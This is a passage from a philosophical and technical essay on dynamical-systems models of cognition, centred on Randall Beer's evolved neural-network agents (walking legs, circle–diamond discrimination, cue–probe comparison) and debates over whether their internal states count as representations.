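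The range with two attractors is essential because the leg passes through the vertical twice in every step and needs opposite torques each time, although the sensor reading is the same. If the network's state simply followed the present angle, as in τ dx/dt = −x + φ, the leg would drift to the vertical and stop. The network therefore has to keep some trace of the recent past, which here is which of the two attractors it is at.

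It is doubtful that the trace represents the direction in which the leg is moving, since it correlates with the direction mostly by causing it. If someone grips the leg halfway through a sweep, x stays at 1 although the leg has stopped. This would be an error only if some part of the system used x as a report of the leg's motion, and none does. It is more natural to look for a representation that acts as an instruction. *Doing Without Representational Specification* describes the usual explanation of behaviour as one in which a representation of what is to be done instructs the motor system, and adds that it matters little whether this representation consists of symbols or distributed network states. The 22 degrees could count as such an instruction, because the network's equation fixes them. But no part of the network fixes how long a step lasts or where the foot will be at a given moment,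 since these also depend on the leg.

The sensor reading is a better candidate for a representation, at least on Bechtel's account of controllers, because it carries information about the leg and the network uses it to regulate the leg. But like the governor's arms, it indicates only the present state of what it measures, so it fails the absence test.

Gallagher and Beer later found the same mechanism in a larger network. The agent had 22 neurons and 15 proximity sensors, and it had to walk left or right along a line to be underneath a falling object when it landed. The best agent missed by an average of just over one unit in the six trials used to score it, with objects starting 10 to 110 units away. By removing neurons one at a time, Gallagher and Beer showed that the leg's swing came mainly from the two torque neurons and the angle sensors. While no object was in view, the leg swung back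 and forth with the foot raised. When an object crossed one of the outer sensors, it switched off an interneuron that had been keeping the foot up. The interneuron's activity was synchronized with the swing, so the object could switch it off only when the leg was swinging towards the object's side. The foot therefore came down at the right time for a step in the right direction.

### Controllers that keep time without sensing

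Networks that evolve without a sensor have to generate the walking rhythm themselves. Biologists call such a circuit a central pattern generator. With no input, its attractor is a cycle, so the torques keep alternating even if the leg is clamped.

Beer, Chiel and Gallagher (1999), in *Evolution and Analysis of Model CPGs for Walking*, analysed large populations of such networks with three, four or five neurons. Performance rose with the number of interneurons. They could divide the ten best networks of each size into dynamical modules, which are groups of neurons that switch together between several stable outputs. When one module switches, it destabilises the current output of another, which then switches and destabilises the next, until the cycle returns to the first module. The reflexive controller has a similar cycle, but it includes the leg. The network's switch reverses the leg, and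 the leg's movement destabilises the network.

Very different connection patterns produced good walking, and in some networks the modules changed during a cycle. Beer, Chiel and Gallagher concluded that there is no compelling reason to expect circuits to divide into parts with separate functions as they gain interneurons. This is a difficulty for anyone who looks for representations by first finding the component that produces one and the component that uses it. Even for these self-sufficient circuits, the three researchers had to analyze the body's mechanics to relate the neural activity to the walking.

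A central pattern generator keeps going when sensation stops, but for the same reason it doesn't adjust when the body changes. If it reverses the torque every 0.8 seconds and the leg moves at half its former speed, each sweep ends halfway. The generator resembles Bechtel's circadian clock in this respect. Its phase could serve as an estimate of where the leg should be at a given moment, and that estimate would be wrong for the slower leg. But only an observer can say where the leg should be, unless some other part of the animal uses the phase as an estimate.

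Gallagher, in *Evolution and analysis of mixed mode neural networks for walking*, analysed nearly four hundred controllers that evolved with unreliable sensing and a body whose physical properties could change. These mixed pattern generators combine the two arrangements. Roboticists still work on this problem. Szorkovszky, Veenstra and Glette (2022), in *Central pattern generators evolved for real-time adaptation to rhythmic stimuli*, note that designers of legged robots typically set the oscillation period as an explicit parameter, which limits how far the gait can adapt. For a virtual four-legged robot, they evolved pattern generators that adjust to external rhythms.

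### Four kinds of sensorimotor regularity

Sensorimotor enactivists need terms for loops of this kind. O'Regan and Noë equate perceiving with mastery of "sensorimotor contingencies", the rules by which movement changes sensation. In *A Dynamical Systems Account of Sensorimotor Contingencies* (2013), Buhrmann, Di Paolo and Barandiaran pointed out that the term had no formal definition and that people used it for several different things. They split the coupled equations into parts for the environment, the body's position, the sensors, the agent's internal state and the motor commands, and defined four structures.

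The *sensorimotor environment* is the way sensory states depend on motor commands when the commands vary freely. To find it, an experimenter deletes the equation by which the internal state sets the commands and chooses the commands directly. For the leg, it is the relation between torque, foot position and the change in the angle reading. A given torque changes the reading faster with the foot up than with it down, because with the foot down the torque must also move the whole body. Applying the definition to the leg stretches it a little, since torque affects how the reading changes and does not set the reading itself. All controllers for this body have the same sensorimotor environment, including those that make the agent fall behind or stand still.

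The *sensorimotor habitat* is the set of paths that the whole system can take once the loop is closed again. In the two-variable model, it consists of the cycle between 22 degrees ahead and 22 degrees behind, and all the paths leading onto it. A reflexive controller and a central pattern generator have different habitats in the same environment. Buhrmann and colleagues compare the environment to the walls of a room, which limit what a person can do there but don't determine whether they meditate or exercise.

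A *sensorimotor coordination* is a pattern within the habitat that occurs reliably and contributes to a task. Alternately pushing and swinging the leg qualifies because it moves the body forward. Swinging the leg in the air is a harder case. It achieves nothing for a controller that Beer scored on distance, but Gallagher and Beer's catcher does it while waiting underneath the object, so there it may count as a coordination. The equations alone therefore do not show which patterns are coordinations.

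In 2013 Buhrmann and colleagues called the remaining structure a *sensorimotor strategy*. It is an organisation of several coordinations that the agent uses because it is better than the alternatives by some standard, such as speed or economy. *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint* calls nearly the same thing a *sensorimotor scheme*. Its example is cooking from a recipe, which requires many coordinations, such as that of hands, knife and eyes in chopping a courgette to the right thickness. Piaget also used the term *scheme*, and *Learning to perceive in the sensorimotor approach* uses his theory to explain how coordinations and schemes change, which the sensorimotor approach had left largely unexplained.

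The 1995 leg has only one coordination, so it has nothing to organise into a scheme. The catcher switches between waiting and stepping, and selection favoured that arrangement, so one could credit it with a simple scheme. But Gallagher and Beer chose the standard for selection, the distance between agent and object. Buhrmann and colleagues allow that norms may come from evolution, feedback control or an organism's self-maintenance. For the autopoietic enactivists, only self-maintenance would make the norm the agent's own, and a simulated leg does not maintain itself.

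Buhrmann and colleagues applied the definitions to a small evolved agent that moves along a line and has to approach narrow bumps and avoid wide ones. Its sensor responds only to changes in the height beneath it, so a single reading cannot distinguish the two. With the input held fixed, the network has attractors for moving at a speed of about 0.6 in one direction or 0.2 in the other, but none for standing still. At a narrow bump, the agent's own movement keeps replacing one attractor with the other, and the agent hovers near the top. At a wide bump, it moves less far through the first region, and one of the attractors captures the network's state, so the agent moves away. While the agent hovers, the attractor always moves before the network's state can reach it. A fast leg controller does reach its attractors, so the fixed-input analysis describes it well. For the hovering agent, the same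 analysis gives the tendencies at each moment, but the stable cycle exists only in the coupled system.

They conclude that nothing inside the agent represents the sensorimotor regularities, because the connection strengths alone do not determine them. The regularities also depend on the sensors, the body and the shape of the bumps. This reasoning is sound, but it only rules out the claim that the network contains the laws of its own interaction with the world. A representationalist might claim only that the inner neuron's state stands in for the steepness of the bump, which would have to be tested separately. Like Beer, they argue that internal state is enough for the past to affect behaviour without any record of it, as it does for the leg at the vertical. They add that the state's tendencies are enough for the possible future to affect behaviour without a forecast.

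### Chaos in a nervous system of one neuron

In the two-variable model, a network that cannot oscillate on its own oscillates when joined to a leg. Froese, Gershenson and Rosenblueth (2013), in *The Dynamically Extended Mind*, looked for a more dramatic case of the same effect to defend the claim that minds can extend beyond brains. They chose chaos, which Skarda and Freeman had found in the rabbit's olfactory bulb. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting point grow until they dominate.

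A smooth system without outside input needs at least three variables to be chaotic. With one variable, the states form a line, and the direction of movement at each point is fixed. The system cannot return to a state it has left, because it would have to reverse direction at a point it has already passed, so it can only come to rest or run off to infinity. With two variables, the states form a plane, and paths can circle. But they cannot cross, because the state at the crossing would have two futures. The Poincaré–Bendixson theorem shows that a path that stays within a bounded region therefore approaches a resting point, a cycle, or a loop that joins resting points. With three variables, one path can pass over another, so chaos is possible.

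Froese and colleagues evolved pairs of identical round agents in an empty, unbounded arena. Each agent had two motors and two sound sensors and emitted a constant sound. The agents scored higher for staying close together. Their first networks had three neurons. The researchers removed one, evolved the networks again to recover performance, then removed another, and were surprised to find that a single neuron was enough. It drove one motor while the other ran at a constant speed. The agents spiralled towards each other and then kept colliding.

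The neuron settles quickly at a fixed value when alone, but in a pair its activity oscillates without quite repeating. The largest Lyapunov exponent measures the rate at which nearby paths separate. It was −0.414 for the isolated neuron, so differences halved about every 1.7 units of time, and 0.091 for the coupled neuron, so differences doubled about every 7.6 units. From the recorded activity of one neuron, Froese and colleagues estimated that the system behind it had three dimensions.

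The extra dimensions come from the bodies. Apart from the pair's position in the arena, its state has five variables: the distance between the agents, the direction each faces relative to the other, and the activity of the two neurons. Extra variables make chaos possible but don't guarantee it. When Froese and colleagues let the agents pass through each other, the system still had all five variables, but both neurons came to rest with the bodies exactly on top of each other. The chaos depended on the collisions, which are abrupt, so the theorem for smooth systems explains the result less directly than the argument suggests.

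### Coupling and constitution

Froese and colleagues used the model to address an objection from the philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers had proposed that a notebook can be part of the memory of someone who relies on it as others rely on their brains. Adams and Aizawa replied that this commits a "coupling-constitution fallacy", because a thing can affect a cognitive process closely and constantly without being part of it. The heart and the lungs, for example, influence each other at every moment, but only the heart pumps the blood.

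Froese and colleagues adopt Chemero's answer that an agent and its environment form a system that cannot be decomposed if the coupling between them is nonlinear, and that the fallacy "is only a fallacy when the coupling is linear". They add the rule that a process is part of a system if it both enables and is enabled by another process in it. This keeps the mind from including everything that affects it. Beer had shown that a two-neuron network becomes chaotic when a regular wave drives it from outside, but the wave does not depend on the network, so it causes the chaos without being part of the system. In the pair of agents, what each one hears depends on what both have done, so both are parts of one system.

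Linearity is the wrong test for whether two coupled things form one system. The heater and the room have linear equations and a linear coupling, yet together they oscillate, which neither can do alone. If having a property that no isolated part can have is enough to make two things one system, then the heater and the room are one system.

The chaotic neuron itself also poses a difficulty. If someone records everything one neuron receives during a run and later plays the recording to the same neuron, starting from the same state but with no partner and no body, its activity will be identical, including the chaos. The neuron cannot produce that activity without input, but we cannot tell from the activity whether the neuron's surroundings constituted it or merely caused it. That depends on the rule about mutual dependence, which Adams and Aizawa can accept as a definition of a system without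 agreeing that everything in the system is cognitive, since predators and their prey also satisfy it.

The model shows that someone who studied only the isolated neuron would never predict how it behaves when coupled to the leg, and that an explanation of the behaviour has to include both the neuron and the leg. This is a substantial result about explanation, and it supports Beer's reasons for treating agent and environment together.

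It leaves the question of representation open. A system can extend into the world and contain many representations, as with Clark and Chalmers's notebook. A system can also be nonlinearly coupled throughout, like the governor and its engine, while people still disagree about whether it has any representations. Adams and Aizawa distinguish cognitive processes from others partly by whether they involve representations whose meaning does not come from convention. For them, then, the question of what the neuron's states represent comes first, and Froese and colleagues do not ask it. Froese and colleagues do acknowledge that their approach still has to explain abstract thought and the ability to withdraw temporarily from interaction.

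In *Beyond the Flesh*, Clark reports the same worry, that tools suited to rhythmic movement may work less well for "offline reasoning". He also reports a common reply, that most activity mixes the two and so favours a single dynamical treatment. Gallagher and Beer had already taken a first step towards a harder task. They replaced the leg with simple motors and permanently switched off all the agent's proximity sensors as soon as it began to move, so it had to reach the landing place of an object it could no longer perceive. Two of three evolutionary runs succeeded. One of the resulting agents had apparently memorised a set of positions, and moved to one of these even when the object's landing place was between them. The other could go to almost any position, with a typical error of about 12 units over 2,000 random trials.

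Such an agent comes much closer to passing the absence test than the walking leg does. Something inside it must vary with where the object was, and this guides its movement towards the object once it can no longer perceive it. Gallagher and Beer asked whether one neuron or a group of them holds the position, and how the network would update that position as the agent moves, but they left the analysis for later. In *Information and Dynamics in Brain-Body-Environment Systems*, a talk given about twenty years after the leg experiments, Beer was still asking under what conditions "we wish to say" that an internal state of such a system represents something.

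## A simulated agent that catches circles and avoids diamonds

Beer's most detailed answer to that question concerns an agent that has to tell two shapes apart. One might explain this ability by saying that the agent forms an inner description of the shape. Beer evolved the agent in 1996 and published a full analysis in 2003. He calls the task "minimally cognitive", meaning that it involves the simplest behaviour that raises questions of cognitive interest. The task requires categorical perception, the sorting of a continuous range of signals into separate classes, as when a listener hears a graded series of sounds as either "b" or "p".

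### Seven rays and fourteen neurons

The agent is a disc 30 units across that slides left and right along a floor. One object at a time falls towards it at 3 units of distance per unit of time. The object is either a circle 30 units across or a diamond with sides of 30 units, standing on one corner. The agent has to end up underneath a circle and as far as possible from a diamond. Its eye has seven rays spread evenly over 30 degrees. Each ray that hits the object excites one sensory neuron, more strongly the closer the object is.

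The seven sensory neurons send signals to five interneurons, which also act on themselves and each other and drive two motor neurons. Each of the fourteen neurons obeys the CTRNN equation

τᵢ dsᵢ/dt = −sᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(gⱼ(sⱼ + θⱼ)) + Iᵢ.

Here sᵢ is the state of neuron i, and Iᵢ is its input from outside the network, which only sensory neurons receive. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is a smooth step that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The bias θⱼ sets how easily neuron j switches on, and the gain gⱼ sets how sharply it does so. The weight wⱼᵢ is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i, positive if j excites i and negative if j inhibits i.

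The time constant τᵢ sets how quickly the neuron responds. If the input to an unconnected neuron changes at a steady rate, the neuron's state follows it τᵢ units of time late. With a time constant of 5, such a neuron would respond to a falling object roughly as if the object were still 15 units higher.

Two more equations complete the model:

dy/dt = −3

dx/dt = 5(o₁₃ − o₁₄).

Here y is the height of the object above the agent, x is the object's sideways position relative to the agent, and o₁₃ and o₁₄ are the outputs of the motor neurons. The system therefore has sixteen variables. The agent always moves at less than 5 units of distance per unit of time.

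Beer fixed the network's wiring, made its left and right halves mirror images, and used a genetic algorithm to set the weights, biases, gains and time constants. The algorithm scored each network on 24 trials, with objects starting up to 50 units to either side. Networks scored higher the closer they ended to circles and the farther they ended from diamonds. Seven of the fourteen evolutionary runs produced agents that averaged above 90 per cent. The best agent, after 80 generations, scored 99.83 per cent on the 24 trials and 97.08 per cent on 10,000 trials with random starting positions.

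Some of the agent's failures follow from the symmetry of its network. A diamond that starts exactly overhead sends identical signals to the two halves of the network, so the agent moves to neither side and catches the diamond.

### What the agent does

The agent first moves to bring any object to the centre of its view, then sweeps back and forth beneath it. With a circle, the sweeps get smaller until the agent is directly underneath. With a diamond, the first half of the movement looks much the same, but at the second reversal the agent pauses and then moves further away.

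To find out which feature the agent used to tell circles from diamonds, Beer tested it on shapes it had not met during evolution. It avoided a circle with a diamond's corner added on either side, but a corner pointing down at the agent had almost no effect. The agent responded mainly to width. A circle is 30 units wide and a diamond 42.4, and the agent switched from catching to avoiding at about 33 whether the object was an ellipse, a wedge or a blend of circle and diamond. However, it caught many objects again at widths around 40, close to that of a full diamond, and this oddity became important in the analysis.

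Beer also swapped circles for diamonds in mid-fall, and diamonds for circles, to find when the agent committed to catching or avoiding the object, but there was no single moment of commitment. Early in a circle trial, a swap changed the outcome. During the first sweep, the agent usually still caught the object even though it was now a diamond. In later sweeps a swap changed the outcome again, except near the reversals, and the agent was reliably committed only at the last reversal, when the catch was almost complete.

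The agent's ability to tell circles from diamonds depends on the object's fall as well as on the agent's network. When Beer held an object still 75 units above the agent, the agent centred itself under a circle and avoided a diamond. At 50 units it did the reverse. The agent would normally have chosen before an object came that close, so evolution had never selected against this behaviour. Beer concludes that, in a very real sense, the network does not "know" the difference between circles and diamonds, and that the distinction arises only through the interaction of network, body and falling object.

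### Two bundles of trajectories

Beer first analyzes all sixteen variables together. Because the object's height decreases throughout a trial, the joint system has no resting point, cycle or other attractor to settle on. The agent therefore distinguishes circles from diamonds entirely during a transient.

We can't picture a path through sixteen dimensions, so Beer plotted three of them: the object's height, its sideways position and the output of interneuron 9. Together they cover the environment, the body and the nervous system. The paths of the 24 trials start along a line and soon form two bundles, one for objects that started on the left and one for those that started on the right. The bundles wind around each other as the object falls. When the object is a circle, they cross three times, then merge on the midline where they would have crossed a fourth time, and the agent stays beneath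 the circle.

Wider objects shift the whole pattern earlier. Past a width of about 33, the bundles miss each other at the fourth crossing and separate, so the agent avoids the object. Around 40, they merge at the third crossing instead, so the agent catches it. Beer reasoned that if the bundles kept unwinding, still wider objects should make them merge at the second crossing and then at the first. As predicted, the agent caught diamonds between about 47.7 and 54.5 units wide, avoided slightly wider ones, and began to catch them again from about 59. This was a severe test of the analysis because evolution had not selected the agent for catching such objects.

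### Freezing the object

The bundles show the pattern but not what produces it. To explain it, Beer separated the agent from its environment by imagining the object frozen at one point in the field of view. The input is then constant, and the network always settles at a resting point, which gives the agent a definite sideways velocity. He repeated this for every point to map the steady-state velocity field. In some regions of the field, the agent would eventually move towards the object, in others away from it, and in others it would stop. In a few regions, the network has more than one attractor, so what the agent does depends on the network's state.

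In a real trial the object moves on before the network settles, so the agent's velocity lags behind the map. This lag produces the sweeps, because a centring region moves the agent towards the midline but the network responds too late to stop it there, and the agent overshoots until a centring region on the other side turns it back. When Beer reduced the lag by shortening the interneurons' time constants, the agent became much worse at telling circles from diamonds.

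The sweeps end in a region of zero velocity in the middle of the map. When the five middle rays all hit the object, the interneurons receive more inhibition than excitation, and the agent stops because their activity is low. The angles of the rays imply that this happens at a height of about 120 units for a centred diamond and about 86 for a centred circle. Below that region is an avoidance region, where the agent moves away from the object. It is also larger and reaches higher for a diamond. At the second reversal, a path under a circle meets only centring regions and turns back, while the corresponding path under a diamond runs into the top of the avoidance region, which cancels the turn.

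Beer also used the position of the bundles relative to the zero region to predict the widths at which the extra catches begin. With circles, the last crossing lies about 13.6 units below the top of the region. Beer assumed that a catch always requires this margin and calculated the width at which each earlier crossing would reach it. The results were close to the observed widths.

Yet the map alone does not determine the outcome. Beer compared four trials, in which the agent correctly caught a circle, wrongly avoided a circle, correctly avoided a diamond and wrongly caught a diamond. In all four, the object passed through the zero region, where, according to the map, the agent should eventually stop. The network reached the resting point before the object left the region in the two catches, but not in the two avoidances. Whether it did so depended on the network's state when the object entered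 the region and on the object's path through it.

### A lesion that lasts a moment

The rest of the analysis traces this behaviour to individual neurons. Interneuron 10 is nearly always off. Without it, the agent avoids diamonds almost as often (99.18 per cent of the time, down from 99.38), but its success at catching circles falls from 95.08 to 88.77 per cent. The other four interneurons inhibit each other, and usually only one is active at a time.

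Interneuron 9 drives the sweeps from left to right. On the final sweep before a catch, interneuron 12 also becomes active, inhibits interneuron 9, and ends the movement early. If this explanation is right, cutting the connection from 12 to 9 just as the circle enters the zero region should make the agent overshoot. Beer cut it at that moment, and the agent moved past the circle and then avoided it. The movement closely resembled the one it makes for diamonds, but came one sweep later than usual.

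This is stronger evidence than removing a neuron for the whole trial would have been, because the prediction was about when the connection mattered. It shows that the dynamical account can identify what a part does, which critics of van Gelder's approach doubted, and can do so without assigning the part any content.

### Choosing what to hold fixed

One can analyse the governor's arms at a fixed engine speed, or the walking network at a clamped leg angle, in the same way, by freezing the input, finding where the system would settle, and then letting the input move again. Beer and Paul Williams later called this the quasistatic approximation. It treats an input-driven system as a series of snapshots, in each of which the system is autonomous. Beer's agent, like the hovering agent of Buhrmann and colleagues, changes too slowly for the method to be exact, so the snapshots show only its tendencies.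 Beer later wrote that cognitive science still had to address the transient, non-autonomous character of coupled systems.

The philosophers Naftali Weinberger and Colin Allen argue in *Static-Dynamic Hybridity in Dynamical Models of Cognition* that others in their field have overlooked this step. Since van Gelder, philosophers have mostly discussed continuity and mutual influence between parts, which are features of coupled differential equations in general. The explanations depend just as much on which quantities the modeller treats as constant and which as changing. Beer treats the object's position as a parameter when he draws the velocity map and as a variable when he follows the object's fall.

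The joint system of sixteen equations for the circle–diamond agent and its environment has no attractors, but the explanation of the agent's sweeps repeatedly refers to them. These attractors exist only when the object is held still, though they are not fictions, since anyone can stop the object and watch the agent settle. The dynamical explanation therefore depends on separating agent from environment, so a dynamicist cannot object to representational accounts merely because they make that separation.

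Weinberger and Allen's other main example is an agent that learns. Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer (2007) evolved small networks that received one of two smells and then had to open or close a "mouth" when food arrived. One smell went with edible food and the other with inedible food, but the pairing could reverse without warning, so the network had to learn the current pairing from reward and punishment. They focused on the simplest successful networks, which had three neurons. They found the attractors with the inputs held constant, then recorded the network's state at the end of each smell and each reward or punishment. These states fell into a few clusters. Treating each cluster as a single state gave them a finite state machine, which has a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. The machine had two cycles, one for each pairing of smell and food.

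Here one can check the division into steps against the attractors, so it is not arbitrary in the way van Gelder said it would be for the governor. Weinberger and Allen conclude that whether a system computes depends on the particular system and its task, and cannot be determined from the type of equation. They also warn against the opposite mistake of treating every convenient division in a model as a division in the thing modelled.

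### Beer's case against representation

After explaining the agent, Beer asked whether the explanation had used representations. Beer argues that inner state is enough for behaviour that depends on more than the present stimulus. But different stimuli can put the agent into the same state, so an inner state need not correspond to any one thing outside the agent. Predicting what the agent will do next may also require knowing the state of its body and environment. Beer therefore regards perception as a perturbation that shifts the agent's own dynamics, an idea from Maturana and Varela.

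Beer found no circle detector or corner detector among the agent's neurons. Although the agent's behaviour depends on the object's width, he found no evidence that any combination of interneurons represents that width to the rest of the network. The interneurons are active several times in both circle and diamond trials, and Beer found no straightforward neural counterpart of a "decision". According to Beer, the meaning of this activity lies in how it shapes the agent's movement and its sensitivity to what comes next. He compares wrongly avoiding a circle to dropping a ball while juggling. The agent and the object fall out of step, but the agent does not contain a false representation of the object.

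Beer left open that other agents might be different. If researchers can reliably find inner configurations that re-present an agent's goals and surroundings, Beer is happy to call them representations. Beer objects only to deciding in advance that the word covers any correlated inner state.

Even in this agent, the negative finding is weaker than the positive ones. Width changes what the agent does, so it must change the network's state at some point, and Beer's pictures show only a few projections of that state. Paul Fitzpatrick, then a student at MIT, looked more closely in *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, using a new agent evolved to Beer's 1996 specification. It too relied on width, and only two of its seven sensors contributed much to the discrimination. As the agent moved past a circle, there was a gap between these two sensors' periods of activity, whereas for a diamond the periods overlapped.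 When Fitzpatrick varied the gap artificially, the agent's behaviour ranged from full attraction to full repulsion.

Fitzpatrick then briefly perturbed each of the five interneurons at different times. Only two were sensitive, and only during a limited period when a perturbation could turn avoidance into a catch. The states of these two neurons correlated with the object's shape and determined what the agent did. But the states of all the other neurons also correlated with width, as one would expect in a network with nearly complete connections. The sensitive period shifted with the object's distance, and when the object fell on the other side, a different pair of neurons took over. Fitzpatrick thought it more sensible to describe the process as a bifurcation.

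The shifting time and place do not show that the agent lacks representations. A computer program may hold a number for a thousandth of a second, at a different address each time, and the number still represents a price. Fitzpatrick's better reason is that a representation needs a user, and it was hard to find one in the agent. On Bechtel's account of controllers, the motor neurons could be the user, as the valve is in the governor. Anyone who thinks a user must do more than that will side with Fitzpatrick.

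The error test raises a further difficulty, because Beer decided what counts as an error when he chose the scoring rule. *Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network* reports a version of the task without a genetic algorithm or other outside optimisation. A robot with essentially the same body and surroundings begins by moving at random, and its network settles into habits. This removes the scoring rule but not the designers' influence, since they arranged the environment and constrained the network so that the stable habits would also be correct.

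### Could the method find a representation?

Some commentaries published with Beer's paper questioned what its negative finding showed. Bullock (2003), in *Making Room for Representation*, pointed out that the finding means little unless the method would have detected a representation if there had been one. An explanation in terms of colliding atoms would mention no representations even if the atoms made up a computer running a program full of symbols. Dynamical analysis might leave out representations in the same way. If it doesn't, it should sometimes find them, and its practitioners ought to know what they would look like. Bullock also doubted that they would be easy to recognise, because an agent's representations might correspond to features that matter to its own mechanisms but have no place in our description of its task.

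This is a request for a control experiment, which the learning networks of 2007 partly provide. The same kind of analysis showed no discrete states in the circle–diamond agent but did show them in an agent whose task required it to keep track of which of two situations it was in.

Manuel de Pinedo and Jason Noble wanted Beer to go further. In *Mind/body problems?*, they argue that the idea of inner representations owes its appeal to internalism, the older belief that thinking goes on inside the head. If we drop that belief, they say, we can keep words such as "knowledge" and "meaning", because these describe the agent and its environment together. They point out that Beer needed a description at the level of the agent, because someone who had only the sixteen equations might never notice that their purpose was to catch circles and avoid diamonds.

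They are right that the description is needed, since even the scoring rule refers to circles and diamonds, but it does not follow that knowledge is spread over agent and environment. Explaining what a key is for requires mentioning the lock, even though the key's shape is a property of the key alone.

In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, Clark objected that people can act against what they know. He imagines a child playing Beer's task as a video game, who sometimes makes a move while knowing it is a mistake. Adults do the same when they read and understand a sign forbidding them to flush a faulty toilet, then flush it anyway. Beer's agent uses the same neurons for judging and acting, so its movements are the only evidence of its judgements, and it cannot judge correctly while moving wrongly.

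This matters for the error test because a judgement that can differ from action can be mistaken in a way that is not simply a failure to do the right thing, so the comparison with juggling no longer covers every case. Clark also questioned Beer's test for a decision, which counts the agent as decided only when a swap can no longer change the outcome. People often decide firmly and later change their minds, and the first decision was still a decision. Clark does not assume that the state carrying the judgement must be neural, since someone can keep track of a number on their fingers, but suspects that in an agent that really knows circles from diamonds, researchers would find inner states that code for the difference. Clark admits that this looks like moving the goalposts, because the usual challenge to Beer's approach had been different.

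### Representation-hungry tasks

Clark and Toribio (1994) raised that challenge in *Doing without representing?*, which introduced the term "representation-hungry" for tasks that seem to require inner representations. Schlosser's *Embodied cognition and temporally extended agency* distinguishes two main types: tasks that involve something absent, such as planning a journey or remembering a face, and tasks that involve something abstract, where an agent must treat things alike although they share no simple physical feature, as when a person recognises valuable objects.

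The circle–diamond task belongs to neither type. The object is normally in view until the agent has nearly finished choosing, and the two classes differ in a simple feature, width. Fitzpatrick tried to make the task more abstract by evolving an agent to separate circles from diamonds of the same width, with limited success. The best agent approached the object to reach a set distance at a set time, then drifted nearer or further depending on small differences in its sensor readings. This strategy was not very reliable.

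Beer concedes that there is "some truth" in the criticism, but argues that the task begins to address the question, because the same object can have different effects depending on the agent's state. Marco Mirolli tested this in *Representations in Dynamical Embodied Agents* (2012), using Beer's method of evolving simple agents and examining what was inside them, and defining representing as "standing in". In the first experiment, on a simple categorisation task like Beer's, none of the agents' internal states met this definition. But agents with no internal state also performed well.

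The agent's eye measures up to seven distances at once, and the agent needs to determine only the object's height, sideways position and shape. When the object is centred and 100 units up, for example, five rays hit a diamond but only three hit a circle. A controller that responds only to its current readings can therefore, in principle, move towards one shape and away from the other. If the agent moves away from a diamond until the diamond is out of view, its new position preserves the result of the choice, so the agent doesn't need to store it internally.

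Beer's experiments with the time constants show that his agent depends on its internal state, and Mirolli's result does not contradict this. Mirolli's result shows that the task never required an agent to keep anything in mind, so we learn little from finding no representation in an agent that performs it.

Mirolli then changed the task slightly to make it more representation-hungry. This time the agents' internal states stood in for something in the sense Mirolli had defined, so they qualified as representations. The same approach was used in both experiments and revealed representations only in the second, which also answers Bullock. Mirolli concluded that researchers who study embodied agents as dynamical systems would do better to accept the notion of representation than to reject it.

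Beer's model still has some force. Brancazio and Meyer (2023) argue in *Minimal model explanations of cognition* that such models can expose mistaken assumptions about what a behaviour requires. If people assumed that telling shapes apart requires an inner description of the shape, Beer's agent proved them wrong, and Mirolli's stateless agents did the same with a simpler design. Neither can show how far this result extends to behaviour that depends on things no longer present.

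### Comparing an object with one that has gone

Beer and Williams (2015) studied an agent that watches one object, the cue, fall past. A second object, the probe, then falls, and the agent must catch or avoid it depending on whether it is larger or smaller than the cue. The agent cannot decide correctly from the probe alone, because the same probe is larger than the cue in some trials and smaller in others.

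They analysed the evolved agent twice, once with dynamical systems theory and once with information theory. The basic quantity in the second analysis is mutual information. For a neuron's activity N and the cue's size C, it is

I(N; C) = H(C) − H(C | N),

where H(C) is the uncertainty about the size before one looks at the neuron and H(C | N) is what remains afterwards. If the cue has four equally likely sizes, the uncertainty is 2 bits. A neuron whose activity reveals only whether the cue was one of the two smaller sizes provides 1 bit. By calculating this at each moment, Beer and Williams could follow the information about the cue from neuron to neuron and find out where the agent kept it until the probe arrived. They could also see when the information about the cue and that about the probe combined into information about which was larger.

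The dynamical analysis again used snapshots. Early in the probe's fall, all trajectories head towards a single attractor. As the input changes, a bifurcation divides the trajectories into one bundle that leads to a catch and another that leads to avoidance. The timing matches in the two analyses, since one neuron carries most information about relative size while the two bundles are furthest apart.

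Beer describes the theories as two mathematical lenses that each show something about the same system, and thinks it is a mistake to ask which one is "right". Weinberger and Allen add a reason why neither reduces to the other. Every trial has a trajectory, but mutual information depends on how a neuron's activity varies across many trials, so it makes no sense to ask how much there was on a single trial.

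The cue is gone when the agent needs its size, so whatever carries that size has a much better claim to pass the absence test than anything in the circle–diamond agent. Mutual information shows that a neuron's activity varies with the size of the cue, but not that the agent uses the activity for that reason. The direct test would be to show the agent a small cue, set the neuron to the value that normally follows a large one, and see whether the agent treats a medium probe as the smaller object. If it did, the agent would be acting on a wrong size, and the error would lie in a state whose normal function is to carry that size.

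A measure in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (2012) has the same limit. It counts the information that an agent's internal states share with the environment beyond what the sensors supply at that moment, which excludes the correlations that any responsive network will have. The agents' scores rose over thousands of generations of evolution. But warm coffee also shares information with a stove that has since been switched off, so a high score doesn't show whether anything uses an internal state to deal with what that state carries information about.

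The information doesn't have to be in the nervous system either. *Information theoretic analysis of computational models as a tool to understand the neural basis of behaviors* (2021) describes agents that Williams and colleagues evolved in 2008 for a similar task, in which objects fell one after another and the agents had to respond to their relative size. The size of the first object could be recovered almost perfectly from the agent's position. The agents had moved to a different place for each size, and could use their position to tell the size when the next object fell. If the position stands in for the size, then the agent has a representation outside its head, and neither Beer's search among the interneurons nor a recording from a brain would have found it.

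## Infants who reach for a toy in the wrong place

Beer and Williams's agent had to act on the size of an object that was no longer there. Infants have a similar problem when someone hides a toy from them, and Piaget turned it into an experiment. *Habituation and Dishabituation in Motor Behavior* describes the usual version, in which an infant faces a box with two wells, A and B, each under its own lid. The experimenter hides a toy at A while the infant watches, waits a short time, and pushes the box within reach. After six of these trials, the experimenter hides the toy at B. Infants from about 7 to 10 months old typically reach for A again, though they have just seen the toy go into B. By about 12 months, most reach for B.

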